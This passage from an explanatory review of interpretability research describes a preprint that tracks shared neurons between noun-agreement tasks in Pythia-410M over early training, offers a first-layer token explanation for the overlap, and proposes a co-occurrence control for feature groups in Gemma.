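*Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026), a September preprint by a different team from the Gemma study's, covers much earlier training steps. Li and Li trained Pythia-410M from scratch and measured it after every update, using attribution patching and 14 tasks from Han and colleagues' battery. For each task they kept the top 983 neurons (1%), and they measured the overlap between two lists as the share of one that also appears in the other.

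The main result concerns two grammar tasks that test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these". One uses regular nouns such as "book" and the other irregular ones such as "child". At step 0, before training, the two tasks' lists of neurons had an overlap of 0.153, or about 150 neurons, compared with about ten expected by chance.

This overlap is 3.6 times as high as Li and Li's baseline of 0.042. The baseline is the average overlap, after one training step, between each of the two tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun ("this old book"), rather than chance or the overlap between unrelated tasks. The numbers can't be compared directly with those of Han and colleagues, because Li and Li's lists are ten times as long relative to the model and their measure gives higher values than the Jaccard similarity Han and colleagues used. An overlap of 0.153 corresponds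 to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.08.

Li and Li do not explain why two tasks share neurons in a network with random weights, but the last word of the prompt may explain much of it. Between 39% and 45% of the neurons for the two main tasks are in the first layer. In Pythia, the MLP in that layer receives only the current token, with no information from earlier ones. If the prompts in both tasks end in "this" or "these", the same change of word will affect many of the same neurons. When the prompts end in an adjective, both prompts in a pair have the same last word, so no first-layer neuron can differ between them. Consistent with this, Li and Li found exactly zero attribution in that layer for the adjective task. However, the first-layer neurons remained when they inserted a random word instead of an adjective, which fits this explanation only if the inserted word differed between the two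 prompts.

The overlap stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 for the first 17 steps. It jumped at step 19 and again at step 80, when it reached 0.53 to 0.61. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. Training therefore more than tripled the overlap present at the start. The membership of the shared set kept changing. Only 165 neurons were in it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered or left it at least three times. This fits the earlier finding that groups stabilize before their membership does.

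The physical reasoning tasks showed no such rise. Apart from a brief spike around step 20, they overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains, and the model had barely begun to learn them. Li and Li suggest that overlap grows only in domains the model is learning, but at this stage the evidence for this comes from one domain, language, and mostly from one pair of tasks within it.

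Both runs used a single small model, and step 80 comes after only about 170 million tokens. The two main tasks are nearly identical, so their overlap is weak evidence about whether code and arithmetic would share neurons before training. Other teams have had little time to repeat the work.

### The control for the Gemma lobes

Li and colleagues did not include an untrained Gemma among their baselines, and none of these other studies tests for the lobes in one. The evidence suggests that an untrained Gemma would still show some kind of code group, because even random networks respond to vocabulary. The useful test would be how well a feature's direction predicts its group.

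A researcher could start with an even simpler control that needs no network. The researcher would treat every token in the vocabulary as a feature that "fires" in each block where the token appears, calculate phi from the same blocks of The Pile, and sort the tokens into two and then three groups. If the tokens split into code and English, and the English tokens then split into dialogue and scientific papers, the way tokens occur together in text would be enough to produce the lobes' pattern of co-firing.
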